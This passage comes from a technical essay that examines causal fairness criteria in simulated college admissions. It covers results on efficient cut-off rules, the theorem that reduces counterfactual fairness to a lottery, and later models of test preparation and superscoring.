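Counterfactual predictive parity doesn't fit this form directly. It compares the share of would-be graduates among each group's rejected applicants, and the admission probabilities affect both the top and the bottom of that fraction. Setting the two fractions equal and multiplying out produces products of unknowns, which a linear program can't handle. Nilforoshan and colleagues get around this by fixing the common share in advance. Suppose it is C = 45%. Each group must then satisfy

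Σ (1 − dᵢ)·pᵢ·(rᵢ − C) = 0

which is linear. The computer solves one program for each value of C and keeps the best answer.

### Why efficient rules are cut-offs

Suppose a rule admits a target-group applicant with a 50% chance of graduating and rejects another target-group applicant with a 60% chance. Swapping them would keep the number of target-group students the same and raise the expected number of graduates by 0.1, so the swap is preferable at every value of λ. An efficient rule leaves no such swaps available, so within each group it admits everyone above some chance of graduating and nobody below it. In the simulated pool, a higher score means a higher chance of graduating, so each group has a cut-off score.

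The efficient frontier consists of the pairs of cut-offs in which the target group's cut-off, measured as a chance of graduating, is no higher than the other group's. If it were higher, the college could reject an applicant just above the other group's cut-off, admit one just below the target group's, and have both more expected graduates and more target-group students. The gap between the two cut-offs equals λ. With λ = 1/4, the printed equations give cut-offs of about a 46% chance of graduating for the target group and 71% for the other group, or scores of about 49 and 60. The college then admits about 55% of the target group and 48% of the other group.

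The single cut-off of 56, which fails all five criteria, is efficient by this standard. It is the best rule for a committee with λ of about 0.04. The rule that admits half of each group is also efficient, and is best when λ is about 0.21.

### Where the criteria's best rules fall

Nilforoshan and colleagues plotted the results with the number of students admitted from the target group on the horizontal axis and the number of graduates on the vertical axis. The efficient frontier starts at the rule that produces the most graduates and slopes down to the right, because admitting more target-group students from there means fewer graduates. The best rule under each of the five criteria lies inside the frontier. Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness share a point, because the best rule under either is a lottery.

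The paper gives no coordinates for these points, and its chart doesn't match the equations printed in the appendix. The chart's vertical axis runs from 22,000 to 30,000, but the printed constants give about 31,000 graduates under a lottery and over 39,000 under the best rule. The figures in this table, rounded to the nearest hundred, come from the printed equations.

| Best rule under | Admitted from target group | Graduates among those admitted |
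|---|---|---|
| No criterion, λ = 0 | 9,000 | 39,400 |
| No criterion, λ = 1/4 | 18,200 | 38,200 |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | 15,400 | 38,400 |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | 4,300 | 39,100 |
| Counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness | 16,700 | 30,800 |

The last three rows use λ = 1/4. The table leaves out principal fairness, whose best rule has to be found by solving the full linear program.

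Under counterfactual equalized odds, the best rule sets a cut-off of about 51 for the target group. Scores predict graduation better in the other group, so no cut-off there can match both the target group's admission rate for would-be graduates and its rate for everyone else. The college therefore has to judge the other group less accurately than it could, for example by applying a cut-off to 91% of its members and deciding the remaining 9% by lottery. The rule then admits about 62% of would-be graduates and 30% of everyone else in both groups.

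Using cut-offs to admit half of each group yields about 1,200 more target-group students and 200 more graduates than this rule. It also yields nearly 8,000 more graduates than the lottery, which also admits half of the target group.

Under the λ = 1/4 objective, the best rule satisfying counterfactual equalized odds falls short of the unconstrained best by the equivalent of about 500 graduates, or about one per cent. The shortfall is about 2,600 for counterfactual predictive parity and 7,800 for the lottery. "Dominated" therefore covers losses ranging from small to severe, and the difference matters to a college deciding whether to adopt a criterion.

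### Two cut-offs and too many equations

The simulation is a single example with chosen constants. To find out how general the result is, Nilforoshan and colleagues proved their Theorem 1, which is based on a counting argument.

An efficient rule for two groups sets one cut-off for each group. Because the number of places is fixed, lowering one group's cut-off means raising the other's, so the college can freely choose only one of them. An efficient rule can therefore satisfy a criterion that imposes one equation, but it can satisfy a criterion that imposes two or more only by coincidence.

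Counterfactual equalized odds, for example, requires the two groups to have equal admission rates both among would-be graduates and among the remaining applicants. In the simulated pool, no pair of cut-offs that fills the places meets both requirements. Cut-offs of about 51.2 for the target group and 58.6 for the other group admit 63% of would-be graduates in each, but they also admit 31% of the remaining applicants in the target group and 28% in the other group. Raising the target group's cut-off a little would equalize the rates among the remaining applicants, but the rates among would-be graduates would then differ.

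The proof shows that a pair of cut-offs can satisfy both equations only by coincidence. Suppose a pair does satisfy both, and the pool then changes slightly so that a few target-group applicants who would not graduate score just above the cut-off instead of just below it. The equation for would-be graduates still holds, but the equation for those who would not graduate fails. Adjusting the cut-offs to fix the second equation would break the first.

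Admission rates of this kind depend on everyone above the cut-off, including applicants with scores of 90 whom no sensible rule would reject. If one group has a larger share of these applicants, the groups' rates differ even when both face the same cut-off. Economists call this infra-marginality, because the rates reflect people far from the margin where decisions are difficult. The problem does not depend on causation, and the paper proves a similar result for ordinary equalized odds.

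The theorem also covers principal fairness, including the version that compares only applicants who share some further characteristic, and many forms of path-specific fairness. It does not cover the strict form of path-specific fairness used in the simulation, which compares applicants with the same group and score. A separate result shows that admission under that form must be by lottery.

The theorem does not apply to criteria that impose only one equation. Demographic parity is one such criterion, and admitting half of each group satisfies it efficiently. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that equal false positive rates and counterfactual predictive parity also impose only one equation each. Such criteria may still produce a poor result. Their example is a hospital programme for patients with complex needs, with about 1,000 places for roughly 43,000 White and 5,600 Black patients. The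 data are synthetic but closely mirror real records.

When the programme enrolled the patients most likely to have high medical costs, 758 of the enrolled patients did have high costs and 205 were Black. Requiring equal false negative rates, so that the programme missed the same share of high-cost patients of each race, cut these numbers to 747 and 113. Black patients more often had high costs, so making the rates equal meant enrolling fewer of them. The requirement had the opposite effect among women aged 25 to 34. Black patients in this group had lower costs, and equal rates enrolled more of them than the rule that found the most high-cost patients.

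### What "almost every" means

By Theorem 1, any rule that satisfies the criterion is dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. Nilforoshan and colleagues explain "almost every" with a test that has three possible scores: low, medium and high. Each possible distribution is a point in a triangle. A pool in which 90% of applicants score high, for example, lies near one corner. The exceptions to the theorem are like a line drawn across the triangle. They exist, but a point chosen at random has no chance of landing exactly on the line.

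When the test score is continuous, the space of possible distributions has infinitely many dimensions, and there is no equivalent of choosing a distribution uniformly at random. The proof uses a substitute called prevalence. It shows that adding a suitable small random change to any starting distribution produces an exception with probability zero.

The phrase does not indicate the size of the loss. If a distribution is very close to the line but not on it, a rule that satisfies the criterion is still worse than an efficient one, though perhaps only slightly. The simulated pool seems to be such a case for counterfactual equalized odds.

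Ties can create exceptions to the theorem that are not rare. In an example from the paper's appendix, half of all applicants have exactly the same value to the college, which has places for three quarters of the pool. The college admits everyone above the tie and fills the remaining places from the tied applicants. Any choice among them serves its objective equally well, so it can choose in a way that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds. It keeps this freedom if the pool changes slightly. The theorem therefore assumes that applicants' values are spread out smoothly, which fits a finely graded test better than one that sorts applicants into three or four bands.

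A more awkward limitation is that the theorem fixes the value of each type of applicant while varying the distribution. This works if the committee values high scores for their own sake. But if it values scores because they predict graduation, changing how scores relate to graduation also changes each applicant's value. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the general case an open problem, though they expect the result to hold. They proved it for counterfactual equalized odds when the chances of graduating in each group follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The results for the simulated pool were calculated directly, so this limitation doesn't affect them.

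### A higher bar for the disadvantaged group

Counterfactual predictive parity imposes a single equation, and it is the only one of the five criteria that can sometimes be met on the frontier. Proposition 2 in the paper shows that it cannot be met there when the target group has the lower graduation rate, which is a common situation.

On the frontier, the other group's bar is at least as high as the target group's. If both bars are set at the same chance of graduating, say 60%, the rejected applicants in each group are those below 60%. More of the other group's rejected applicants are close to 60%, because that group has better chances overall, so a larger share of them would have graduated than in the target group. Raising the other group's bar widens this gap, because it adds even stronger applicants to that group's rejected pool. The two shares can be equal only if the target group faces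 the higher bar, which puts the rule outside the frontier.

The proof assumes that chances of graduating follow a beta distribution in each group, with the same spread parameter across groups but a lower mean in the target group. Nilforoshan and colleagues also needed to limit the values of those parameters, but the later version by Corbett-Davies and colleagues removes these limits.

The simulated chances are not exactly beta distributed, but they behave similarly. The best rule under the criterion has a cut-off of about 64 for the target group and 53 for the other group. It admits 13% of the target group and 69% of the other group, and about 45% of the rejected applicants in each group would have graduated. A committee would choose these cut-offs if it subtracted about 0.15 of a graduate from its total for every target-group student it admitted.

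In effect, the criterion treats the larger share of overlooked talent in the better-off group as an injustice to that group. A smaller share of the target group is ready for college because its members had fewer opportunities, and the criterion therefore requires the college to admit fewer of them.

### Graduates or additional degrees

The objective counts degrees earned by admitted students. It ignores the degrees that rejected applicants earn elsewhere, so the college gets full credit for a student who would have graduated anyway. Nilforoshan and colleagues define a decision's value as the value of admitting an applicant relative to rejecting her, which suggests counting only the degrees that admission adds.

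In these equations, the two ways of counting favour different people. For an applicant with preparation M, admission raises the chance of graduating by

gain(M) = logistic(M) − logistic(M − ½)

The logistic curve is steepest at zero and equally steep at equal distances on either side of it. The gain rises with M as long as the curve is steeper at M than at M − ½, and it peaks where the two slopes are equal. That happens when the two points lie at equal distances on either side of zero:

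M = −(M − ½), so M = ¼

Admission most helps applicants who are slightly better prepared than the target group's average of M = 0, raising their chance of graduating from 44% to 56%. A very well prepared applicant with M = 3 gains about three percentage points, from 92% to 95%, and a very badly prepared one with M = −3 gains about two.

This changes the ranking of the rules. If the college admitted nobody, about 53,000 of the 100,000 applicants would earn a degree. The single cut-off of 56, an efficient rule, adds about 3,900 degrees to that number. A lottery, the worst rule in the table above, adds about 4,300, and admitting only the applicants below 56 would add about 4,800.

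The right measure depends on who is deciding. A college that has to fill its classes with students who can finish the course has good reason to count its own graduates, while a state that pays for several colleges has more reason to count additional degrees. Whether a criterion leads to a dominated rule therefore depends on the objective, and the study's objective is only one of the reasonable ones. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that admission multiplies everyone's odds of graduating by the same amount. If a selective college helped its best prepared students most, the cut-off would look better.

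### Who has to agree

The swap argument works only if everyone ranks applicants within each group the same way and agrees on which applicants are worth admitting if there is room. They may still disagree about how much diversity matters.

That is easier to accept when the committee sees only one test score than when it has essays, grades and interviews, as real committees do. One member may prefer the gifted musician while another prefers the better mathematician. They would then disagree about whether swapping one applicant for the other is an improvement, so fewer rules are dominated. Some rules that satisfy a fairness criterion might be efficient for such a committee.

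A rule can be dominated even when committee members disagree about what to maximize. Suppose one member counts graduates and another counts additional degrees. They rank strong applicants differently, but both would rather admit a middling applicant than a very weak one from the same group. Both would therefore prefer to change a lottery by moving places from each group's lowest scorers to its middle scorers, which leaves the number of target-group students unchanged. The lottery is dominated by this modified rule, although not by the cut-off rules.

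Corbett-Davies and colleagues extend the theorem to any committee that wants more of both total academic strength and target-group students, however it weighs them. For example, a committee might value its first thousand target-group students much more than the next thousand. Under the theorem's conditions, no rule that such a committee would rank highest satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or path-specific fairness.

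All of these preferences concern who is admitted and what happens to them afterward. Someone who values equal admission rates among equally capable applicants for their own sake might not prefer the dominating rule, and could reasonably accept fewer graduates to get those equal rates. Whether outcomes are the right standard is an ethical question that theorems about efficient rules cannot settle.

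### Allowing a small gap

The theorem concerns exact equality, which no college would insist on. Regulators and software usually accept a gap of a few percentage points. Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider only exact equality for simplicity, but say their critique applies in spirit to approximate versions.

In the simulated pool, the tolerance needed to remove the inefficiency depends on the criterion. Cut-offs of about 51.4 for the target group and 58.5 for the other group admit 62% and 63% of would-be graduates, respectively, and 30% and 29% of everyone else. This rule is efficient and misses counterfactual equalized odds by about 1.5 points, so a tolerance of that size is enough. Principal fairness needs a tolerance of about three points. Counterfactual predictive parity needs about seven, because the rule that produces the most graduates leaves a gap that wide between the groups in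 the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated, and every other efficient rule leaves a wider one.

Another approach is to penalize unfairness instead of forbidding it. A researcher's blog post, *navigating tradeoffs*, gives an invented example of two classifiers, one trained with a penalty for treating men and women differently. The penalty cuts the measured imbalance from 0.11 to 0.051 and raises the error only from 0.149 to 0.15. Small concessions to fairness often make the results only slightly worse because, near the best rule, a slight change in the cut-offs replaces applicants with others who are almost as good.

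Allowing a tolerance removes the waste but still limits how much diversity a college may choose. The efficient rule that nearly satisfies counterfactual equalized odds admits 46% of the target group, while a committee with λ = 1/4 prefers to admit 55%. Among applicants who would graduate, the committee's preferred rule admits the target group at a rate 11 percentage points higher than the other group. Among applicants who would not graduate, the gap is about 15 points. No ordinary tolerance would allow gaps this large. To come close enough to satisfying the criterion, which is meant to protect target-group applicants, the committee would have to admit about 2,900 fewer of them than it wants.

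## Why counterfactual fairness can reduce admissions to a lottery

In the simulated pool, a lottery is the only admissions rule that satisfies counterfactual fairness. This result does not depend on how well test scores predict graduation. An example with two possible scores, low and high, shows why.

### A proof with two scores

Suppose both groups contain the same mix of people. Half would score low in either group, and 30% would score high in either. The remaining 20% would score low in the target group but high in the other group, where they would have had better teaching and coaching.

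The committee sees only each applicant's group and score, so an admissions rule consists of four admission probabilities: t_low and t_high for the target group, and o_low and o_high for the other group. Counterfactual fairness gives one equation for each probability.

| Applicants | Their scores had their group been different | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, low score | 50 in 70 low, 20 in 70 high | t_low = (5/7)·o_low + (2/7)·o_high |
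| Target group, high score | All high | t_high = o_high |
| Other group, low score | All low | o_low = t_low |
| Other group, high score | 20 in 50 low, 30 in 50 high | o_high = (2/5)·t_low + (3/5)·t_high |

Replacing o_low with t_low in the first equation gives t_low = (5/7)·t_low + (2/7)·o_high, which simplifies to t_low = o_high. The second and third equations then make all four probabilities equal. If the college has places for half its applicants and wants to fill them, every applicant gets a 50% chance of admission.

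Suppose the college admits only high scorers. It rejects every low scorer in the target group, although two in seven of them would have got in as members of the other group. The college can't admit only those applicants, because it can't tell them apart from the rest. If it gives all the target group's low scorers a better chance, it must do the same for low scorers in the other group, who would also have scored low in the target group. But that raises the chance the target group's low scorers would have had in the other group, so the college must raise their chance again. The adjustments end only when low and high scorers have the same chance of admission.

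The committee needs a lottery because it cannot identify the 20% of applicants whose scores depend on their group. If it could, it could admit them along with the 30% who score high in either group, which would fill the places exactly and treat all applicants as they would have been treated in the other group. The lottery would still be the only solution to the equations even if just one applicant in a thousand had a score that depended on group.

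### The general theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues extend the argument to any finite number of scores in their Theorem 2, which also covers path-specific fairness when it compares applicants with the same group and score. Their proof starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission, say 70%. Fairness requires this to equal the average chance they would have had in the other group. Nobody's chance is above 70%, so the average can reach 70% only if every score they might have had there also carries a 70% chance. If every score was possible for them, then everyone in the other group has a 70% chance, and the same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone in the first group does too.

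In the simulated pool, a target-group applicant who scores 52 would most likely have scored between 58 and 64 if they had belonged to the other group, but any score is possible.

The two-score example doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because nobody who scores high in the target group would score low in the other. An appendix to the paper covers such cases with Markov chains, which move at random from one state to another. Here, the chain moves an applicant back and forth between the groups, each time drawing her new score from the scores that people with her current group and score would have had in the other group. If the chain can get from any record in a set to any other but can't leave the set, all the records in it must have the same chance of admission. In the two-score example, the chain can get from any of the four records to any other, so all four must have the same chance.

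The appendix also has a version for continuous scores. One of its conditions fails in the simulated pool, where scores have no upper limit and a few applicants would very probably land in a range that almost nobody in the other group reaches. The conclusion still holds, and a short derivation shows why. For each person, let d_t be her chance of admission with the score she would have in the target group, and d_o her chance with the score she would have in the other group. The average squared difference between them is

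E[(d_t − d_o)²] = E[d_t²] − 2·E[d_t·d_o] + E[d_o²]

Among people with the same target-group score, fairness makes the average of d_o equal to d_t, so E[d_t·d_o] = E[d_t²]. Fairness towards the other group likewise gives E[d_t·d_o] = E[d_o²]. Together these imply E[(d_t − d_o)²] = 0, so d_t equals d_o for essentially everyone. The derivation requires both groups to have the same mix of background factors, which the simulation guarantees by assigning groups at random. Although the definition refers only to averages, in this pool it requires each person to have the same chance in both groups, so it can't be met by favouring some people with a given score and disfavouring others.

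### If the committee also knew applicants' ages

Theorem 2 allows decisions to depend on anything that a change of group would not affect. Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this by giving the committee each applicant's age and assuming that group has no causal connection with age. The college may then run a separate lottery for each age. For example, it could admit 60% of 18-year-olds and 30% of 25-year-olds, but an 18-year-old who scored 90 would have the same chance as one who scored 30.

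They call this restriction a largely unintended consequence of the mathematics, but allow that it might sometimes be desirable. Colleges probably wouldn't want it. In effect, the theorem leaves the committee with only the simplest of the three methods that Kusner and colleagues proposed for building a fair forecast, which is to use only recorded facts that an applicant's group does not affect.

### When every score shifts by the same amount

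Nilforoshan and colleagues note an exception to the theorem. Cut-offs can be fair if a change of group adds the same number of points to everyone's score. They don't apply this exception to their own equations, though doing so would take only one deletion. The following figures are derived here, not taken from their paper.

Remove the product E·M from the score equation, which leaves

T = 50 + 4·E + 4·M + 7·U_T

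Moving an applicant from the target group to the other group raises her opportunity E by 1, which raises her preparation M by 1. Her luck stays the same, so her score rises by 4 + 4 = 8 points, whoever she is. A rule is counterfactually fair if it gives a target-group applicant with any score the same chance of admission as an other-group applicant who scored eight points higher.

Scores average 50 in the target group and 58 in the other, with the same spread of about 11.4 points in each. Cut-offs of 50 and 58 therefore admit half of each group and fill the places exactly. No applicant's admission depends on her group. For example, a target-group applicant who scores 52 gets in, and she would also have got in with a 60 in the other group.

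This rule is also on the efficient frontier. An applicant at the cut-off has average preparation for her group, and her chance of graduating is 50% if she is in the target group and about 70% if she is in the other. Any applicant the college could add from the other group has less than a 70% chance, and any it could drop from the target group has at least a 50% chance. The college could therefore produce more graduates only by admitting fewer target-group students. The rule is best for a committee that values each target-group student at an extra 0.2 of a graduate, and it produces about 7,000 more graduates than a lottery.

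Under counterfactual fairness, the college still cannot choose its level of diversity by admitting more or fewer target-group students, because only one pair of cut-offs eight points apart fills the places exactly. But this is a much milder drawback than having to ignore test scores.

### Which case is more realistic

Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, because race probably affects test scores in complex ways that differ from person to person. That seems right, since the same coaching helps some pupils much more than others, and a pupil who already had an excellent teacher has less to gain from a better school.

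If the groups have the same mix of background factors, a difference in the spread of their scores rules out a constant shift, which would leave the spread unchanged. With the product term included, the simulated groups have standard deviations of 11.5 and 13.3 points.

Silva showed that no experiment can reveal how a person's scores in the two groups are related, so equal spreads would not prove that the shift is constant. If each applicant in the simulation without the product term had separate test-day luck in each group, the shifts would vary by about ten points around their average of eight. The observable data would stay the same, but the cut-offs of 50 and 58 would be unfair and only a lottery would pass.

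The exception is somewhat broader than a constant shift. It applies whenever each score in one group corresponds to exactly one score in the other. For instance, if belonging to the other group multiplied everyone's score by 1.2, cut-offs of 50 and 60 would be fair. Fair cut-offs would still be possible with a maximum score, because it would only merge the scores of applicants who get in anyway.

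### Why exact equality matters so much

If the product term is restored but multiplied by 0.01, shifts in the target group average 8.01 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Under the best pair of cut-offs, only about 13 of the 33,333 target-group applicants would get a different decision than they would have in the other group. Exact counterfactual fairness still rules out those cut-offs and permits only a lottery, which would result in thousands fewer graduates.

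In the original simulation, the cut-offs that admit half of each group violate counterfactual fairness for 4% of the target group. The exact criterion does not distinguish these cut-offs from a rule that violates it for everyone.

Allowing a small gap in admission probability would help if the college averaged the gap over the whole target group, because that average is at most 4 percentage points. But the definition applies to each score separately. Target-group applicants who just reach the cut-off are certain to get in, while about half of them would have missed the other group's cut-off had they belonged to that group. Their gap is about 50 points, which is more than any reasonable tolerance would allow.

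A gradual cut-off avoids this problem. Suppose the chance of admission rises steadily from zero to one between scores of 41 and 61 in the target group, and between 48 and 71 in the other. The fairness equation then holds to within about four percentage points at every score. The rule fills nearly all the places and keeps most of the increase in graduates that sharp cut-offs achieve over a lottery. The theorem holds for exact fairness, but a college that accepts small gaps can do much better than a lottery.

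### Which group the committee sees

For path-specific fairness, the published result depends on which group the committee sees in the imagined world, and Nilforoshan and colleagues handle this in two different ways. In their worked equations, the committee sees the changed score and the applicant's real group, as it does in the corresponding table in the 2023 paper by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. In the proof, the committee sees the changed score and the changed group.

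If the committee sees the real group, the equations for the two groups are separate. As long as the test has a finite range of scores and the switch could lead to any of them, each group gets its own lottery, in which all applicants have the same chance of admission whatever their score. That chance can differ between the groups. For example, a college could admit 60% of the target group and 45% of the other group, which also fills the places exactly.

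The rule fails counterfactual fairness if the committee sees the changed group, because a target-group applicant's chance of admission would fall from 60% to 45% in the imagined world. To satisfy the criterion, the committee must then give everyone the same chance.

The paper's chart confirms that the published result uses the changed group, because it places the best rule under path-specific fairness at the same point as the best rule under counterfactual fairness. The chart adds a quarter of a graduate for each target-group student, so an average target-group applicant is worth 0.75 of a graduate, and an average applicant from the other group is worth about 0.68. If each group could have its own lottery rate, the best rule would therefore admit the entire target group and a random 25% of the other group, and would be at a very different point on the chart.

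The exception for constant shifts also requires the committee to see each applicant's changed group. Without the product term, the test route adds four points to everyone's score, so cut-offs four points apart are then fair. If the committee sees the real group instead, an applicant faces the same cut-off in both worlds, and the four points can turn a rejection into an offer.

This detail affects what the theorem implies for affirmative action. Keeping the applicant's real group was meant to let a college consider race openly while guarding against bias in the test. The theorem as proved applies to a stricter criterion that also blocks the direct effect of group on the decision. The main objection to path-specific fairness still holds, because neither version lets the committee use test scores in the original simulation. But the claim that everyone must have the same chance of admission does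 not hold for the criterion defined in the worked equations.

### Applying the criterion to predictions

Silva defends counterfactual fairness by distinguishing forecasts from decisions. He describes the criterion as a filter that determines which information a predictor may use, and says the predictor should then be as accurate as that information allows. He says anyone who expects the criterion alone to produce efficient allocations has "seriously misunderstood" it.

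The critics had some reason to apply counterfactual fairness to decisions, because Kusner and colleagues, in one example, describe the fair predictor as "the actual decision of giving the loan".

Moving from decisions to predictions does not by itself avoid the theorem. The proposed solution is to base predictions on background factors that group does not affect. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a later paper by the inventors of the criterion, states that the prediction may depend on group and other recorded facts only through those factors. Any such predictor is fair by construction, but the college has to infer the factors from the record.

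To test this with the two-score example, suppose a fair predictor gives 40% to people who would score low in either group, 60% to those whose score depends on their group, and 80% to those who would score high in either. The college doesn't know which kind of person each applicant is. Kusner and colleagues propose reporting the average prediction over all the background factors that fit the applicant's record. The table compares these averages with the average that the same people would have received in the other group.

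| Applicants | Reported prediction | Average report had their group been different |
|---|---|---|
| Target group, low score | 46% | 49% |
| Target group, high score | 80% | 72% |
| Other group, low score | 40% | 46% |
| Other group, high score | 72% | 66% |

The reports are not counterfactually fair. The theorem applies to any number calculated from group and score, whether the college calls it a prediction or a chance of admission. Picking a possible background factor at random would not help, because the odds of picking each one also depend on the record.

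Kusner and colleagues acknowledge in a supplement that predictions will generally depend on group when the record does not reveal the background factors exactly. They reply that this comes from comparing different people who share a record, whereas each person's own prediction depends only on her own background. But the table compares the same people in both groups, and their numbers still change.

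The defence works if the record reveals everything relevant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* that each record has exactly one counterpart in the other group. They prove that the most accurate fair prediction is then an average of the best ordinary predictions for the record and its counterpart, weighted by group size. In the pool without the product term, a 50 in the target group corresponds to a 58 in the other group. Both applicants would get a prediction of (1/3)·50% + (2/3)·70%, or about 63%. Admitting the half of the pool with the highest predictions would produce the cut-offs of 50 and 58.

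The defence also works approximately when the counterparts are uncertain. Zhou and colleagues prove that the unfairness of a prediction is at most the largest error in the estimated counterpart multiplied by the steepest rate at which the prediction changes. In the original simulated pool, an extra point on the test raises the predicted chance of graduating by at most about two percentage points, so an error of three test points would matter little. With a sharp cut-off, the same error can turn an offer into a rejection, so Silva is right in this respect to separate predictions from decisions.

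The college could estimate how much better prepared each applicant is than the average member of their group and use that as its fair prediction. For Rosa, the target-group applicant who scored 58.4, the estimate would be about 0.67 units of preparation. If she had belonged to the other group and scored 68.7, it would have been about 0.74. Her true value is 0.8. Admitting the half of the pool with the highest estimates gives roughly the same two cut-offs as admitting half of each group, and those cut-offs fail exact counterfactual fairness.

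Researchers still define the criterion for the kind of predictor the theorem covers. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies it to functions of a person's features and group. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues train a neural network to estimate what people's other characteristics would have been in a different group, and penalise predictions that change as a result. This penalty can allow a little unfairness in exchange for accuracy, which the exact criterion does not permit.

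Group can still influence a decision that uses a counterfactually fair prediction. Silva suggests that an institution could first use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and then rank the remaining applicants by the fair prediction. The ordinary prediction uses scores affected by group, so some applicants would fail the screening but would have passed it had they belonged to the other group.

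## Simulations in which applicants choose how much to prepare

In the 2022 simulation, an applicant's preparation and test score don't depend on the college's admissions rule. Real applicants decide how long to study, whether to take the test and whether to retake it, and these choices burden some families more than others. Several later models include such choices, and although none tests the five causal criteria, they show what a causal model of test scores would have to contain.

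### Effort and retakes

Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, model students who can take a test once or twice. The test has a mathematics section and a verbal section. A student's first mathematics score is

X₁ = f(η·x₁) + δ₁

where x₁ is the effort she puts into mathematics, η is her ability, meaning how fast effort makes her better at it, and δ₁ is luck. The function f turns proficiency into points, and each further gain in proficiency adds fewer of them. If she retakes the test, she keeps what she has learned, adds effort x₂ and has fresh luck:

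X₂ = f(η·(x₁ + x₂)) + δ₂

The verbal section works the same way. Each applicant chooses her effort to maximize her final score minus her costs. Effort costs a poorer applicant more, and so does retaking the test, which may involve travelling and missing work. In these equations, money affects scores only through how much applicants study and how often they take the test.

Colleges use scores from the two sittings in different ways. Suppose a student gets 600 in mathematics and 700 in verbal the first time, then 680 and 610 the second. Under single-sitting scoring, the college uses her higher total from one sitting, 1,300. Under superscoring, it adds her best score in each section to get 1,380.

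Counting a student's best sitting or her superscore rewards luck. Suppose she takes the test twice without studying in between, and luck has a standard deviation of 30 points in each section. On average, her better total score will be about 24 points above her true level, and her superscore about 34 points above. Students who can afford only one sitting get neither bonus.

The scoring method also affects how students study. Under superscoring, a student who was lucky in mathematics can stop studying it and work only on verbal, whereas under single-sitting scoring she has to keep studying both. Ling and colleagues prove that, when costs rise in proportion to effort, students study no more before the first sitting under superscoring than under single-sitting scoring, and sometimes less, because a bad result is easier to make up for later.

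Superscoring can help poor students too. If each extra hour of study is harder than the last, preparing two subjects for the same sitting is harder than preparing them for separate sittings. With the simulation's squared costs, one unit of effort in each subject costs 2² = 4 if a student prepares both together and 1² + 1² = 2 if she prepares them separately. Some able students with high costs would therefore apply only to a college that lets them prepare one section for each sitting.

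### A pool fitted to SAT data

Ling and colleagues fitted a pool of 10,000 students to the College Board's 2025 SAT figures, in which the richest fifth of students outscores the poorest fifth by 134 points in mathematics and 129 in verbal. The researchers had to decide how much of this gap exists before anyone studies for the test. One appendix puts that share at 40%, while another describes cutting the ability gap by 40%, which would leave 60%. In any counterfactual, the share determines how much a poor student's score would rise if only her costs changed to match a rich student's.

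The model also makes a strong assumption about the cost of a retake. It expresses the $60 registration fee as a percentage of family income and subtracts that number directly from a score that runs from 0 to 1. At an income of $20,000, a student retakes the test only if she expects to gain more than 300 points on the SAT's 1,200-point range. That threshold seems far too high for a $60 fee, even allowing for travel and lost wages. Under superscoring, 95.3% of the richest fifth retake the test, compared with 47.4% of the poorest fifth.

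The college has 500 places and wants the 500 ablest students. The poorest fifth makes up 12.6% of applicants and 5.0% of the ablest 500, or 25 students. Besides the two existing scoring methods, the researchers tried three corrections:

- The variance tax mixes the better and worse sittings, for example in the ratio 3 to 1. With that ratio, the 24-point bonus for a lucky sitting falls to 12.
- The attempt correction (Full-Information Score Correction in the paper) takes the superscore and subtracts the average bonus from luck for the number of sittings.
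- The contextual correction subtracts a different amount for each wealth group, so that the college rejects about the same share of the ablest students in every group.

The false negative rate in the table is the share of a group's most able students that the college rejects. The last column is calculated from the published rates and group sizes.

| Scoring rule | Poorest fifth's share of places | False negatives, poorest fifth | False negatives, richest fifth | Rejected among the ablest 500 |
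|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sitting | 1.2% | 76% | 8.2% | 73 |
| Superscoring | 1.4% | 76% | 8.6% | 76 |
| Variance tax | 1.8% | 64% | 5.6% | 58 |
| Attempt correction | 2.8% | 52% | 9.5% | 70 |
| Contextual correction | 6.0% | 16% | 15.1% | 69 |

The 76% rate is the same under single-sitting scoring and superscoring, although Ling and colleagues attribute it to superscoring. It is also calculated from only 25 students, so one more rejection would raise it by four percentage points. When the researchers varied the amount of luck and how heavily students discount future costs, the rate for the poorest fifth averaged 76% under single-sitting scoring and 68% under superscoring.

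A second pool, with equal numbers of applicants from each fifth, helps to separate the causes of the poorest fifth's loss of places. The poorest fifth made up 23.2% of the most able students in this pool. When only retakes cost the poor more, the poorest fifth got 13.4% of the places under superscoring and 12.8% under single-sitting scoring. When studying also cost them more, their share fell to 10.0% and 10.2% respectively. Most of the loss therefore comes from the higher cost of retakes for the poor, the assumption that looks most exaggerated.

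The best correction depends on the college's goals. The variance tax misses the fewest able students overall, but it still rejects 16 of the 25 able students from the poorest fifth. The contextual correction rejects only 4 of those 25, but it rejects a larger number of able students from rich families. Its aim resembles the half of counterfactual equalized odds that concerns would-be graduates, except that it applies to the ablest 500 students instead of those who would graduate if admitted.

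The simulation doesn't show whether the attempt correction would discourage retakes, because the researchers applied it to students who had prepared for ordinary superscoring. They did the same with the contextual correction, reasoning that a fixed deduction doesn't change how many points an extra hour of study adds. This reasoning holds for students who care about their score, but those who care about getting in might study less if a lower required score made admission safe, or more if it made admission achievable.

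### Paying for points

In Ling and colleagues' model, studying makes students better at the subject. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates applicants who can pay to raise their scores but whose chance of success depends only on their original score. The disadvantaged group has less money to spend. A program that learned by trial and error to predict success admitted every advantaged applicant who would have succeeded, but only 22% of the disadvantaged applicants who would have succeeded.

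The researchers then changed the information the program received and its rewards for each decision, to make the two groups look more alike. The program then admitted every applicant in both groups who would have succeeded, with almost no loss of accuracy. One of the changes lowered the disadvantaged group's cost of raising a score, which the researchers compare to subsidized education. But changing only the program's rewards worked just as well, so the subsidy wasn't necessary in this simulation.

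### Whether to take the test at all

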